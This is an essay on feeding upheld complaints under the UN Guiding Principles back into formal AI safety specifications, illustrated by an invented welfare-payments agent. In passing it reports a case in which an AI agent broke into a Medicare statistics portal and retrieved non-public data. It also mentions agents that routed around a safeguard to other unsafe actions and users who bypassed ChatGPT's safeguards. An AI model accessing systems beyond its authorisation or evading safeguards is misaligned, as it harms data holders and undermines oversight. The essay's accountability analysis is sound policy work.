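# Using grievance mechanisms and remedies to revise AI safety specifications

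## Grievance mechanisms, safety specifications and the idea of connecting them

In human rights practice, a grievance mechanism is a standing procedure through which people who think a business has wronged them can complain and seek a remedy. In computer science, a safety specification is a formal statement, in logic or mathematics, of a property that an AI system must satisfy. The idea of connecting them addresses cases where an AI system meets its specification but someone is still harmed. If an investigation finds a complaint justified and traces the harm to the specification, the complaint should be able to lead to a change in the specification, under rules that determine who drafts, checks and approves the change.

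### The Guiding Principles

The usual reference point on the human rights side is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), a set of 31 principles with commentaries. A Special Representative of the UN Secretary-General drew them up, and the Human Rights Council endorsed them in June 2011. They apply to all states and companies and have three pillars. Principles 1 to 10 cover states' duty to protect people against human rights abuse by third parties, including companies. Principles 11 to 24 cover companies' responsibility to respect human rights. Companies should avoid infringing people's rights and deal with any harm they are still involved in. Principles 25 to 31 cover access to remedy for people harmed by business.

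The Principles create no legal liability of their own. Their opening text rules out reading them as adding new obligations under international law, and the commentary to Principle 12 separates a company's responsibility to respect human rights from legal liability, which is largely a matter for national law. So a company with no complaint channel falls short of the Principles but does not break any law for that reason alone. Governments have also taken up the principle on company-run complaint channels unevenly. Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 29*, an archived and now outdated survey, covers nineteen countries' national action plans, which set out how governments will apply the Principles. It found no reference to that principle for ten of the countries, including the Netherlands and the United States.

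A company's responsibility to an injured person depends on its part in the harm. Under Principle 22, a company that finds it has caused or contributed to a harm, such as a mining company whose dam poisons a river, should provide a remedy or cooperate in providing one. If a business partner did the harm and the company is linked to it only through its products or services, the company need not provide the remedy itself, though it may help. A jeweller who bought the mine's gold through a trader, and did nothing to contribute to the pollution, is probably only linked to the harm in this way.

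A remedy is whatever puts a harm right. The United Nations commentary lists apologies, restitution, rehabilitation, compensation, punitive sanctions such as fines, and guarantees that the harm will not happen again. It defines a grievance just as broadly, as "a perceived injustice evoking an individual's or a group's sense of entitlement". That sense of entitlement may rest on a law, a contract, a promise, a custom or a general idea of fairness.

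The third pillar provides for three kinds of mechanism. The first is the courts, which are at its core (Principle 26). The second is non-judicial mechanisms that states should also offer (Principle 27), such as national human rights institutions, ombudsperson offices and government complaints offices. The third is mechanisms outside the state (Principles 28 to 30). Companies, industry associations and groups of stakeholders run some of these, and regional and international human rights bodies form a separate category. The state's mechanisms are meant to be the foundation of the system, but the commentary to Principle 26 names several of their well-known weaknesses: claims can cost too much, lawyers can be hard to find, and some legal systems give people no adequate way to combine their claims. These barriers matter most when harms are modest for each person and spread over many people, as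 harms from faulty automated decisions tend to be.

Under Principle 29, companies should set up or join an *operational-level grievance mechanism*. This is a complaint channel that a company runs, alone or with others, and that people affected by its business can use directly. They can use it without trying any other route first, and they can raise any legitimate concern, even if they don't allege a human rights abuse. The channel should not keep anyone from going to court, and companies should not use it to undermine trade unions.

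According to the commentary, these channels have two functions. They let companies hear of harms directly and put them right before they grow. They also help companies detect harms that their own assessments missed. By analysing trends and patterns in complaints, companies can spot systemic problems and, in the words of the United Nations text, "adapt their practices accordingly". Principle 31 also lists continuous learning among its criteria for an effective mechanism.

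In 2011 "practices" would mostly have meant things managers could change by giving instructions, such as how guards behave at a mine gate or how a buyer treats its suppliers. When an AI system makes the decision, part of the practice is built into the system. If engineers have proved that the system obeys a formal specification, making a lasting change to the practice may require revising that specification.

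### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the fullest account of what such a proof would involve. This position paper brought several research agendas under one name and definition. It starts from a weakness of testing, which can show that a system is unsafe but not that it is safe. Its example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for several months, but whose safety precautions users got around within a day of its release. For systems that could do serious damage, the paper calls for quantitative guarantees like those regulators expect for aircraft and nuclear plants.

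A guaranteed safe AI system, on their definition, comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that three components produce together. The *world model* is a formal description of how the system's outputs change its surroundings. The *safety specification* states, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* is the procedure that proves that the system satisfies the specification given the world model, or that puts a bound on the probability that it does not. For a world model $W$ and a specification $\varphi$, the verifier has to establish something like

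$$P_W(\text{the system violates } \varphi) \le \delta,$$

where a complete proof is the case $\delta = 0$. The definition adds a condition on the world model, which should cover every possible future effect that is relevant to the specification and, where feasible, should err on the side of caution. It also adds a condition on the specification: this should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, and collective deliberation should ideally determine what those criteria are.

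Without a world model, a verifier can only check relations between a system's inputs and outputs, but people mostly care about the effects of those outputs. For example, whether medical advice does harm depends on the patient's body, so checking a specification that forbids harmful advice requires a model of the body.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, and a verifier has proved a system safe over $n$ steps relative to that model, they calculate that the system should be safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a hundred steps, that is about 90 per cent. The calculation accounts for errors in the world model but not for a specification that leaves out a harm somebody would have wanted to forbid,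 and it is hard to see how one could estimate the probability of such an omission in advance.

They also grade specifications on a scale from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which captures everything humans might want in every context. Nobody has a level 7 specification. Hand-written specifications for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise are at level 3. Anything as general as "do no harm" is much harder to specify, because "harm" has disputed borderline cases and the measurable proxies for it can differ from actual harm.

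Dalrymple and colleagues briefly argue that formal specifications make democratic oversight easier, since regulators and other outsiders can read them, audit them and dispute the assumptions. Developers in other safety-critical industries already have to submit their assumptions to this kind of challenge. The paper also suggests monitoring a system while it runs, and switching to a trustworthy backup if observations contradict the world model. But the main text describes no complaint channel for people harmed by a verified system, and no remedy for them.

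### Where that work stands in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding this line of research through a £59m programme, described in *Safeguarded AI* (2026). David Dalrymple led the programme first, and Nora Ammann, another author of the 2024 paper, leads it now. It originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should affect the world only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

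That plan has changed considerably. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised programme thesis of May 2026, reports that £18m meant for training specialised AI models has gone to modelling and verification tools instead, and that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. According to an ARIA interview (2025), the programme dropped the training work because it had come to expect that many of the capabilities it wanted to fund would arrive anyway. Its demonstrations now focus on cybersecurity, a very different setting from welfare offices.

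Guarantees of this kind are not yet achievable for the most capable general-purpose systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, says that quantitative verification is currently neither common nor practical for frontier AI and cannot support strong assurances about how frontier systems behave. World models that people can analyse formally are also still a research goal. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), a vision paper, argues that the next generation of agents should learn such models, and points to early results that suggest this is feasible.

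*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, gives the most detailed picture of agents built on language models. The review found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for a whole task, and specification was the bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated plain-language requirements into a formal planning language with the right meaning only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the time. The review also describes a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which a safeguard blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. These numbers deserve some caution because the review gives seven of its nine main claims the lowest grade for certainty, since each rests on one or two studies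 in narrow domains. Newer models may well translate better.

The trend matters more here than the exact figures. As AI makes proofs easier to find, mistakes in the specification account for more of what can still go wrong, because even a flawless proof doesn't protect anyone if it proves the wrong property. Ammann makes the same point about trust, which "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions" as verification scales up.

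### A payments agent that keeps its rule

An invented case illustrates how this can happen with a system far simpler than a frontier model. A ministry hires a company to run an AI agent that reviews welfare payments. The agent compares claimants' declarations with other records, raises a discrepancy flag when the two disagree, and may then suspend the payment. Its safety specification contains this rule: after a discrepancy flag, do not suspend payment until a notice has been sent.

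The rule is a hand-written specification for a limited property, the order of events in a log, so engineers could plausibly verify it today without understanding how the agent works internally. They would only need to put a small, checkable piece of software between the agent and the payment system, which refuses any suspension if the log shows a flag and no notice after it. The verifier then has to prove something only about that software and the log. Suppose it does, and the proof is correct.

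Now the agent flags a claimant who is in hospital. The notice goes to the claimant's home, where nobody opens it. The agent suspends the payment, and the rent goes unpaid.

Engineers use the word *trace* for a recorded sequence of states that a system and its surroundings passed through. In outline, the trace in this case is a flag, then a notice, then the suspension of the payment. The rule forbids traces in which the suspension comes straight after the flag, so it allows this one, where the notice came in between. Nothing malfunctioned and the proof still holds, even though the patient has lost the payment.

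Systems engineers call this the difference between verification and validation. The glossary of *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), the predecessor of the 2026 agenda, distinguishes verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). The payments agent passes verification but fails validation, at least for this claimant. The drafters wanted people to have a chance to respond before losing their income, but they required only that a letter be sent, as a stand-in for informing the claimant. Dalrymple and colleagues worry mainly about stand-ins that fail when a powerful system optimises against them, but this one fails because of an ordinary hospital stay.

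A careful drafter might have thought of claimants in hospital but missed those who have just moved house or cannot read the language of the letter. A rule requiring that the claimant has actually *received* the notice would be better, but it concerns an outcome, so the verifier would need a world model that covers post, absences and much else about claimants' lives. Monitoring the system as it runs would not necessarily help either, because a monitor compares observations with the world model's predictions. In this example, the patient knows whether the letter was read, but nobody recorded it.

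Under Principle 5 of the United Nations text, the state keeps its human rights obligations when it hands a service to a private company, so the ministry is still responsible. The company's own agent stopped the payment, so the company can hardly argue that it is merely linked to the harm, and under Principle 22 it should provide a remedy or cooperate in one. The patient should be able to complain to the company first and still have the option of going to a court or an ombudsperson. If other hospital patients report the same thing, the problem is systemic, and the practice the company needs to change is a line in a formal specification.

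### The proposal

The proposal is to build a path from the complaint to that line. The company opens an operational-level grievance mechanism that people affected by the agent can find and use. When someone complains, an investigator works out what happened and which part of the system failed. If the investigation finds the complaint justified, it is an *upheld complaint*, and the company remedies the harm to that person without waiting for any change to the software. Analysts then look for patterns across complaints. Where a pattern suggests that the specification is at fault, drafters write a proposed change to it in formal terms. Before the change can take effect, engineers check its effects, including whether the system would still satisfy the changed specification. A body with the authority to decide then adopts or rejects the change, and an adopted change is an *amendment*. The company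 tells the people who complained what has changed and continues to accept complaints, including about the new rule. The whole path, from complaint to adopted amendment and back to the people affected, is the *revision loop*.

The rule permits suspending the patient's payment but does not require it, so the company could retrain the agent to give people more time to reply and leave the specification alone. For many complaints that would probably be the sensible response. But the proof would not cover the new behaviour, so the next update to the agent could bring the old behaviour back and the verifier would pass it. If the remedy includes a guarantee that the harm will not happen again, and the company wants that guarantee to be as strong as its other safety claims, it has to change what the verifier checks.

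A more serious worry is that complaints provide information only after the harm, and only from people who manage to complain. A patient who never saw the notice may not know why the money stopped, or that a company was involved. A ministry could and should also learn about hospital stays from sources such as audits, tribunal rulings and interviews with claimants before launch. But complaints can reveal cases that none of the system's designers thought to look for.

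Some parts of the loop are much more developed than others. Companies and public bodies already take complaints, investigate them and provide remedies, though the quality varies widely. Researchers have tested ways to write rules in logic and check systems against them. Turning an upheld complaint into an adopted amendment is still a proposal, and no organisation is known to run the whole loop.

One reason may be that the proposal joins two literatures that hardly refer to each other. The Guiding Principles cover policies, procedures and practices, and contain nothing on formal specifications. The guaranteed-safe literature allows for public deliberation over what a specification should contain, but contains little about the people for whom the specification turns out to be wrong. Ammann's 2026 thesis comes closest to addressing this gap. Among the programme's open problems, it lists the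 question of what institutional mechanisms could keep verified systems accountable and open to challenge once they are in use.

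## The eight effectiveness criteria, turned into tests

The Guiding Principles partly answer Ammann's question about how verified systems could stay open to challenge. Principle 31 lists eight criteria for an effective non-judicial grievance mechanism. Seven apply to every such mechanism: it should be legitimate, accessible, predictable, equitable, transparent, rights-compatible and a source of continuous learning. The eighth, engagement and dialogue, applies only to operational-level mechanisms. According to the commentary, all eight criteria matter because people have to know about a mechanism, trust it and be able to use it, and because a bad one can leave them feeling more powerless than before they complained.

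Most of the detail comes from the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR), which launched its Accountability and Remedy Project in 2014. The project dealt first with courts, then the state's other complaint bodies, and finally mechanisms outside the state. OHCHR's *Improving accountability and access to remedy* (2020), the report on that last phase, sets one objective for each criterion and lists ways to meet it. OHCHR (2021) is a short version of the list for people who run mechanisms, and OHCHR (2024) is a guide to what the Principles mean. According to that guide, the drafters piloted an early version of the criteria and then revised them to fit how mechanisms work in practice.

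The criteria describe complaint channels in general. Applying them to a revision loop requires tests that an outsider could run by checking records or asking people. In the table below, the second column condenses Principle 31 and its commentary. The tests and signs of failure are proposals, written with the payments agent in mind.

| Criterion | Meaning | Test for a revision loop | Sign of failure |
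|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | The intended users trust the mechanism, and somebody answers for the fair conduct of each case. | The case log shows that nobody who wrote or owns the specification can reject or close a complaint about it. | Claimants' advisers tell people to skip the channel and go straight to a tribunal. |
| Accessible | All intended users know of it, and those who face barriers such as language, cost or fear of reprisal get help. | A claimant can complain by phone, by post or in person without mentioning an AI system, a rule or a right. | Nearly all complaints come from people who have a lawyer or a caseworker. |
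| Predictable | The procedure is public, with an indicative time frame for each stage and clarity about the possible outcomes. | The published timetable runs from the complaint to the decision on an amendment, and the company reports how often it keeps to it. | The time frames stop at the point where the company upholds a complaint. |
| Equitable | Complainants have reasonable access to the information, advice and expertise they need to take part on fair terms. | Before any finding, the complainant receives the trace of the case, the rule in plain language and the help of an adviser who can read both. | The company answers with a formula, or refuses to show the rule. |
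| Transparent | The parties hear how their case is going, and the public learns enough about the mechanism's performance to have confidence in it. | A public register lists each pattern of harm, the rule concerned and what the company decided. | The company publishes only the number of complaints it received and closed. |
| Rights-compatible | Outcomes and remedies accord with internationally recognised human rights, even if nobody framed the complaint in those terms. | Every remedy and every proposed amendment comes with a written assessment of its effects on other people's rights. | Complaints stop because the harm has moved to people who are less able to complain. |
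| A source of continuous learning | Lessons from complaints improve the mechanism and prevent future harm. | Every pattern that analysts trace to the specification gets a dated decision, with reasons. | Complaints with the same cause keep arriving, and nobody has proposed a change. |
| Based on engagement and dialogue | The company consults the intended users on the mechanism's design and performance, and resolves grievances by talking with the people who raise them. | Claimants' groups can name something in the mechanism's design that changed because of their comments. | Complainants receive a final decision without ever having spoken to anyone. |

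Ranking Digital Rights, a programme that scores technology and telecoms companies on what they publish, offers a precedent for these tests. The questions in its *G6. Remedy* include whether a company discloses time frames for its complaint procedures and the number of complaints it has received, and whether it offers evidence that it is providing remedies. Two assessors looking at the same company would probably give the same answers.

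For legitimacy, OHCHR suggests giving the mechanism its own budget, letting it decide which complaints to accept, and restricting staff moves between the mechanism and the business operations that people complain about. In a revision loop, those operations include the team that owns the specification. An engineer who wrote the notice rule can explain it to an investigator, but has a reason to see a complaint about it as a misunderstanding.

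The equity test goes further than the United Nations text because formal specifications make it harder for complainants to understand the information they receive. OHCHR recommends that complainants get copies of the relevant information and a chance to comment before anyone makes an important decision. A company could meet that recommendation by giving a hospital patient a page of temporal logic and inviting comments. Dalrymple and colleagues are right that outsiders can read and dispute a formal specification, but those outsiders are people like regulators with engineers on staff, and a patient would need an adviser to do the same.

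Formal methods help test predictability. According to OHCHR's 2024 guide, a predictable mechanism should produce similar results in similar factual situations. This is usually hard to check because no two disputes, at a mine for example, are quite alike. But two claimants can have the same trace, and a simple search of the records would show whether investigators upheld one complaint and rejected the other.

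A company can't pick only the criteria it likes, since each depends on the others. For instance, a grievance channel that is hard to reach yields fewer lessons.

### How far continuous learning reaches

Of the eight criteria, continuous learning is the one that gives the revision loop its textual basis. The commentary recommends regular analysis of the "frequency, patterns and causes" of grievances. Suppose that eleven hospital patients complain about the payments agent in one quarter, and investigators uphold all eleven complaints. The frequency is eleven a quarter. The pattern is that every one of these people was in hospital when the notice reached their home. The cause is the rule, which counts a notice as given once somebody has sent it. (Whether eleven complaints are enough to establish a pattern is a statistical question.)

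According to the commentary, such analysis can help whoever runs the mechanism "identify and influence" the policies, procedures or practices that should change to prevent future harm. These would include the specification, so the commentary supports amending it in response to complaints. It also supports looking for the causes of complaints rather than only counting them.

OHCHR's 2020 report also recommends complaint databases that analysts can break down by gender and user group. It recommends that the mechanism advise the company on which groups a harm affects, how to respond, and how to verify afterwards that the risk is under control. Verification matters for a specification because an amendment can pass every formal check and still fail to address the harm that prompted it. The report further recommends that state regulators use information from company mechanisms when they look for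 gaps in law or policy. A ministry that learned of the eleven complaints could ask whether its other contractors use the same rule.

But the wording goes no further than "influence". The people who run the mechanism can advise the specification's owners, who can decline the advice. Principle 31 contains no procedure for turning a finding into a proposed amendment. Its commentary uses the word "regular" but sets no deadline, and neither text requires anyone to adopt a change or even answer a proposal. A company that analysed the eleven complaints, filed a memo and left the rule alone could plausibly claim to have learned from them.

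This omission is defensible, because the criteria have to work for a farm's telephone hotline as well as for a government ombudsperson, and a duty to adopt changes would be a bad idea anyway. Eleven upheld complaints show that the rule failed eleven people, but not that any particular replacement would be better for the thousands of other claimants it would govern. A duty to reply avoids this problem, so the test in the table requires a dated decision with reasons. The company may still refuse to change the rule, but its refusal has to be on record, where the ministry and the next complainant can read it.

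### Confidential settlements and public lessons

Some of the criteria are in tension with each other. The commentary on transparency recommends publishing statistics and case studies, and the same passage recommends keeping the parties' dialogue and identities confidential where necessary. Confidentiality often helps people settle, but it can also keep everyone else from learning from the case.

The company might offer the hospital patient the missing payments, the late-rent charges and a further sum, on condition that both sides keep quiet. The patient may well prefer this, since it is quick and the neighbours never hear about the hospital stay. Suppose the company then makes the same offer to the other ten, and they accept. All eleven have a remedy, but nobody outside the company knows that the rule has a gap. The company may or may not fix it, and the ministry has no reason to ask, so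 a twelfth patient could lose a payment in the same way.

OHCHR asks for an "appropriate balance" between disclosure and confidentiality, and each mechanism decides where that balance lies. It should work out its disclosure policy with the people affected, make clear when it will keep things confidential, and then apply the policy consistently.

A revision loop can settle it more easily than most, because the drafters of an amendment need to know only that a flag came first, then a notice to an empty home, then a suspension, and roughly how many days lay between them. They don't need the name, the diagnosis, the sum of money or anything said during the talks. So the mechanism could tell every complainant at the start that the order and rough timing of events will enter the record whatever the settlement provides, and that everything else can stay private.

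This does not fully resolve the conflict. In a small town, a hospital stay and an approximate date may be enough to identify someone, so the mechanism might have to release traces in batches or show them only to an independent reviewer. A company that cannot buy silence about the fault may also offer less money, leaving someone it has already harmed worse off. One way to avoid this is to pay compensation on a published scale instead of negotiating it.

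### Dialogue between two parties and a rule for everyone

The eighth criterion raises a different problem. Under the Guiding Principles, company mechanisms should reach agreed solutions through dialogue, partly because a company cannot credibly judge a complaint against itself. This makes sense for the individual remedy, since the patient and the company are the right people to discuss the patient's rent. But the specification governs every claimant, so the two of them should not settle its revision alone.

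Suppose the two of them agree that payments won't be suspended until the claimant confirms receipt of the notice. This suits the patient but could harm claimants who took no part in the dialogue. Those who never answer letters would keep receiving money that the ministry might later reclaim, which could leave them in debt. If the agreed rule instead replaced the letter with a phone call, deaf claimants would be worse off than before.

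Under rights-compatibility, OHCHR's 2024 guide says that finding an acceptable outcome can mean balancing the rights of different groups, and that a careless remedy can entrench existing inequalities. The guide also divides the eighth criterion into engagement, which means consulting whole groups of affected people, and dialogue, which is the method for resolving a particular grievance. An amendment calls for both. Dialogue can settle the patient's own remedy and produce a proposal for a new rule, and consultation with claimants' groups can then show whom the proposal would hurt. Principle 31 requires consultation only on the design and performance of the mechanism, so consulting people about the specification goes beyond what it requires.

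The company can therefore promise the patient an immediate personal exception and a decision on the proposed rule by a fixed date, but it can't honestly promise the new rule. It should make this clear before the talks begin, or it will fail the predictability criterion. The patient ends up with a weaker guarantee for other people than the two parties might have agreed on their own. That seems right, given how many others the rule would affect.

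### How company mechanisms perform

OHCHR's 2020 report found that few non-state grievance mechanisms were fulfilling the role the Guiding Principles envisaged. People reported serious trouble finding, accessing and using them. Remedies were "usually partial at best", often because the mechanism lacked the mandate or the money to do more. OHCHR drew on more than 100 interviews with people who had used, run or studied such mechanisms, consultations in 16 countries, and reviews of over 200 studies and submissions and over 600 events, news reports and grievances. This evidence is broad, but "few" is a judgement rather than a count, and the material also covers industry schemes and development banks.

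The report also describes a trade-off that is hard to avoid. A company's own mechanism is well placed to deliver a remedy, but people may not trust it because it lacks independence. People may trust a mechanism run by an outside body, but it may not be able to deliver much. The payments company, for example, can restore a payment the same day, but claimants have good reason to doubt its findings about its own software.

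The World Benchmarking Alliance (2024), a non-profit that ranks companies, compared results over five editions of its human rights benchmark, which began in 2017. The benchmark covers companies in high-risk sectors, including information and communication technology manufacturing. The table shows the share of companies that met each requirement.

| Criterion | Requirement | At the start | Latest assessment |
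|---|---|---|---|
| Accessible | A channel open to outside individuals and communities | 41% | 66% |
| Accessible | Channels in all local languages | 35% | 48% |
| Rights-compatible | A commitment to remedy harms the company caused or contributed to | 16% | 30% |
| Predictable and transparent | Details such as response times | 20% | 14% |
| Engagement and learning | An account of how users took part in the design and performance of the mechanism | 8% | 6% |

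Companies have improved on the requirements they can meet by setting up a channel or announcing a policy, but they have slipped on the two that would give complainants some power over companies. The last row is the most worrying because, according to OHCHR's guide, research suggests that the quality of engagement during design matters more than any other single factor in whether people will trust and use a mechanism.

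The 2023 edition shows the same gap on its own. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Access to grievance mechanisms without trust and ownership hinders just remedies* reports that 76 per cent of companies had a channel for outsiders, but 10 per cent showed that they involved users in its design, and 5 per cent explained their procedures, time frames and outcomes well enough to build trust. Half of the ten best companies involved users, which shows that it is possible.

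The 2026 *Corporate Human Rights Benchmark* covers around 100 companies and uses a shortened method with five measurement areas, one of which is remedies and grievance mechanisms (World Benchmarking Alliance, 2026). The top ten companies all scored at least 87.5 out of 100 in that area, and four of them scored 100. Five of the ten are oil or mining companies, and none is a technology manufacturer.

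Evidence on AI is thinner and less direct. The current edition of the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Digital Inclusion Benchmark* assesses 200 of the most influential digital technology companies on what they disclose in English. Its indicators, set out in the *Digital Inclusion Benchmark 2026 Methodology* (2024), include a commitment to remedy and a grievance mechanism for outside individuals and communities, but the headline results cover other topics. Only 24 of the 200 companies meet expectations on AI governance, and few explain how they engage outside stakeholders on AI. On child rights, 79 per cent score zero. According to the open-data platform Wikirate, one element of the child rights indicator is a channel through which children, their families or their representatives can complain, so most of the 200 companies presumably got no credit for one.

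The same 200 companies also do little to look for harm in advance. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* reports that 77 of them have published AI principles and that none showed proof of a comprehensive human rights impact assessment of its AI systems. Without such assessments, companies would have to rely on complaints to find nearly all harms.

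Ranking Digital Rights covers fewer companies in more depth, assessing over 300 aspects of company policy, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance. None of the 14 large technology companies in its 2025 index scored more than 50 out of 100 overall, the digital rights group Access Now reported. Ranking Digital Rights' *Score changes since 2022* (2025) compares the 13 companies that were also in the 2022 edition. Ten improved, while X fell by almost 15 points, partly because it stopped disclosing how it oversees human rights. These overall scores don't show how well the companies provide remedy. Ranking Digital Rights' *G6a. Remedy* scores remedy separately for 12 telecoms companies in 2022, and the results vary widely, with Telefónica at 78 per cent and Ooredoo at zero. Telefónica still led the next telecoms index, from Ranking Digital Rights (2026), with 57 per cent overall.

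### Good scores and actual remedies

None of these scores shows how many people obtained a remedy, or whether it was any good. At a 2014 meeting, specialists were already complaining of a lack of information on whether non-judicial mechanisms provide remedy in practice (Access Facility, *Expert meeting report on “Sharing experiences and finding practical solutions”*, 2014). They also doubted that universal criteria were useful for such a wide range of mechanisms.

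More recent evidence supports this. *What do three recent corporate human rights benchmarks tell us* (Cole, 2026) found a gap between policy and practice in all three benchmarks. In one of them, on forced labour in 45 food and beverage companies, the American companies led on commitments and governance but fell below the global average on remedy. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap among governments. Across 135 countries, it found evidence of implementation in only 55 per cent of the cases where a framework for governing AI was active.

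OHCHR replies that the criteria do cover outcomes. The 2024 guide explains that rights-compatibility is a minimum standard for what complainants get, and the other criteria make a good result more likely. The guide describes the criteria as "a floor, not a ceiling". Whether a remedy is effective depends on the circumstances and on the judgement of the people harmed, so the guide does not define an effective remedy in the abstract and treats those people's views as essential to any assessment of a mechanism.

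This is a convincing reading of Principle 31, but it answers the complaint about evidence less well. The World Benchmarking Alliance concedes that rights-compatibility is harder to measure than some other criteria, and part of its evidence for progress is that 27 per cent of companies now describe how they would provide a remedy or have provided one. So someone scoring companies from a distance can end up assessing their documents, even on the criterion about outcomes.

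The tests in the table have the same weakness. A company could publish a register, meet every deadline and give well-written reasons for never changing anything. The payments company and the ministry can measure outcomes better than a benchmark can, because they hold the records. They can ask former complainants whether the remedy was adequate and, if the law allows it, match suspensions against hospital admissions to see whether patients are still losing their payments after an amendment.

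## Who can complain, and how they find out that they can

People don't complain about a system if they don't know it affected them. The hospital patient may well blame the bank or a clerk instead. So before a company decides who may complain, it has to decide how people will find out that they have something to complain about.

### Notice

*Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, covers states and companies that use AI systems they did not develop. The group, a panel of independent experts, drew on more than 75 written submissions, interviews and consultations. It considers the lack of transparency about where AI is used a key obstacle to remedy. It wants states to create ways to notify people before a system goes into use and when the system affects their rights. It cites Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making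 as an existing notice requirement.

Many states and businesses would struggle to give such notice because, as the Working Group also found, they have little awareness of the AI systems they have deployed. The Working Group recommends public registers of these systems. Registers would probably help journalists and advice centres more than claimants, who are unlikely to consult one when a payment fails to arrive.

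A general announcement that the ministry uses AI would do little for someone whose payment is stopped by the payments agent a year later. It would be more useful to tell people at the time of the suspension that an automated system stopped the payment, why it did so, and what number to call to complain. This notice should not go only by post, since the first letter went to an empty home. Nearly everyone in this position eventually notices the missing money, so the company could send a text message on the day the payment was due, and give hospital social workers the same information.

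### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Nobody in the Australian government knew for weeks. The agent was internal, lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and had the task of researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

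OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of past agent runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The email went to an address meant for security tip-offs from the public, and staff found it about a day and a half later. The news reached the Prime Minister's office nine days after the email was sent. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts".

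No patient is known to have suffered from this security incident. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the portal held aggregated data and that OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had accessed patient records. But the case shows why notice matters. Services Australia has a round-the-clock security operations centre, yet it could not complain for almost three months because its systems had not detected the breach. A welfare claimant has far less chance of discovering what an agent did.

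Under the payments agent's rule, OpenAI would count as having notified the agency in the early hours of 10 September, although nobody there read the message until the following afternoon.

A company that finds a harm in its own records should therefore open a case itself, contact the person within a fixed number of days and keep trying until someone replies. The payments company could search its log for suspensions that came only a few days after a notice and where the claimant did not respond. That search would miss some people and include others who had ignored the letter, but it would not depend on claimants working out what had happened.

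### Who has standing

Standing is the right to bring a complaint. Principle 29 of the Guiding Principles extends it to "individuals and communities who may be adversely impacted", without requiring them to be customers or users. This matters for AI because the people a system harms often never use it. The payments agent affects the claimant, but it is the ministry that uses it. Services Australia was not using OpenAI's agent either. A channel that requires an account with the company would exclude both the claimant and Services Australia.

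When relatives, representatives or organisations complain, it helps to separate any request for a remedy for a particular person from any request to review the rule.

A remedy involves the patient's money and records, so the patient must request or agree to it, unless a legal guardian acts instead. A daughter who finds the unpaid rent should still be able to open the case. The company could resume the payments immediately and wait for the patient's consent before showing the daughter the file. The commentary to Principle 25 says that in some mechanisms an intermediary seeks the remedy on behalf of those affected.

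Nobody has to consent to a review of the rule, because the rule is not a private matter. An advice centre that has seen six similar cases should be able to request a review even though it has lost nothing itself. So should a hospital social worker, or a ministry caseworker who uses the agent every day.

The Working Group describes a precedent from employment, a 2021 collective agreement at the delivery company Just Eat in Spain that set up an algorithm commission to pass on information and supervise changes to algorithms. The agreement lets workers' representatives follow the changes as well as complain about the results. Welfare claimants rarely have a union to negotiate such an agreement, so the ministry might have to fund an organisation to represent them.

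The drawback of wide standing is that a group that opposes all automated decisions could file a hundred requests for review and keep the analysts busy for months. A reasonable condition is that each request must describe a sequence of events that the rule allows and explain whom it would hurt. A request based on six hospital cases would easily meet that condition, as would a request based on a single case.

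### Harms that have not happened yet

The commentary to Principle 29 says a company's channel should be open to people who believe they "are being or will be adversely impacted". A claimant with an operation booked for next month can therefore complain now.

Part of judging such a fear is much easier with a formal specification than with a mine, where it might mean predicting whether a dam will hold. An engineer can check the notice rule and see that it permits a flag on Monday, a notice on Tuesday and a suspension on Wednesday. A letter from the hospital would settle the remaining question of whether this claimant is likely to be away at the time. The company could then block suspensions on that account until the claimant is home, and pass the sequence to its analysts before anybody has lost a payment.

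A complaint about a feared harm would therefore be upheld only if the specification permits the harm and the complainant is realistically exposed to it. Some worries are too general for this test. A claimant who thinks no machine should ever stop a welfare payment has a legitimate concern, but the ministry and parliament should answer it, since no change to the notice rule would resolve it.

### Where the complaint goes and what it contains

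The patient knows the ministry's name and perhaps nothing else. A company runs the agent for the ministry, and another company may have developed the underlying model. Each of these organizations has a reason to send the patient to one of the others.

UK law makes this problem worse, according to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concludes that AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, which are often less powerful and worse placed to spot risks. The lawyers Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, reply that deployers must stay responsible for how they use AI, and that a business which accepts a supplier's terms is presumed to understand the system's risks. That presumption may be fair between two companies, but the patient has not agreed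 to any terms.

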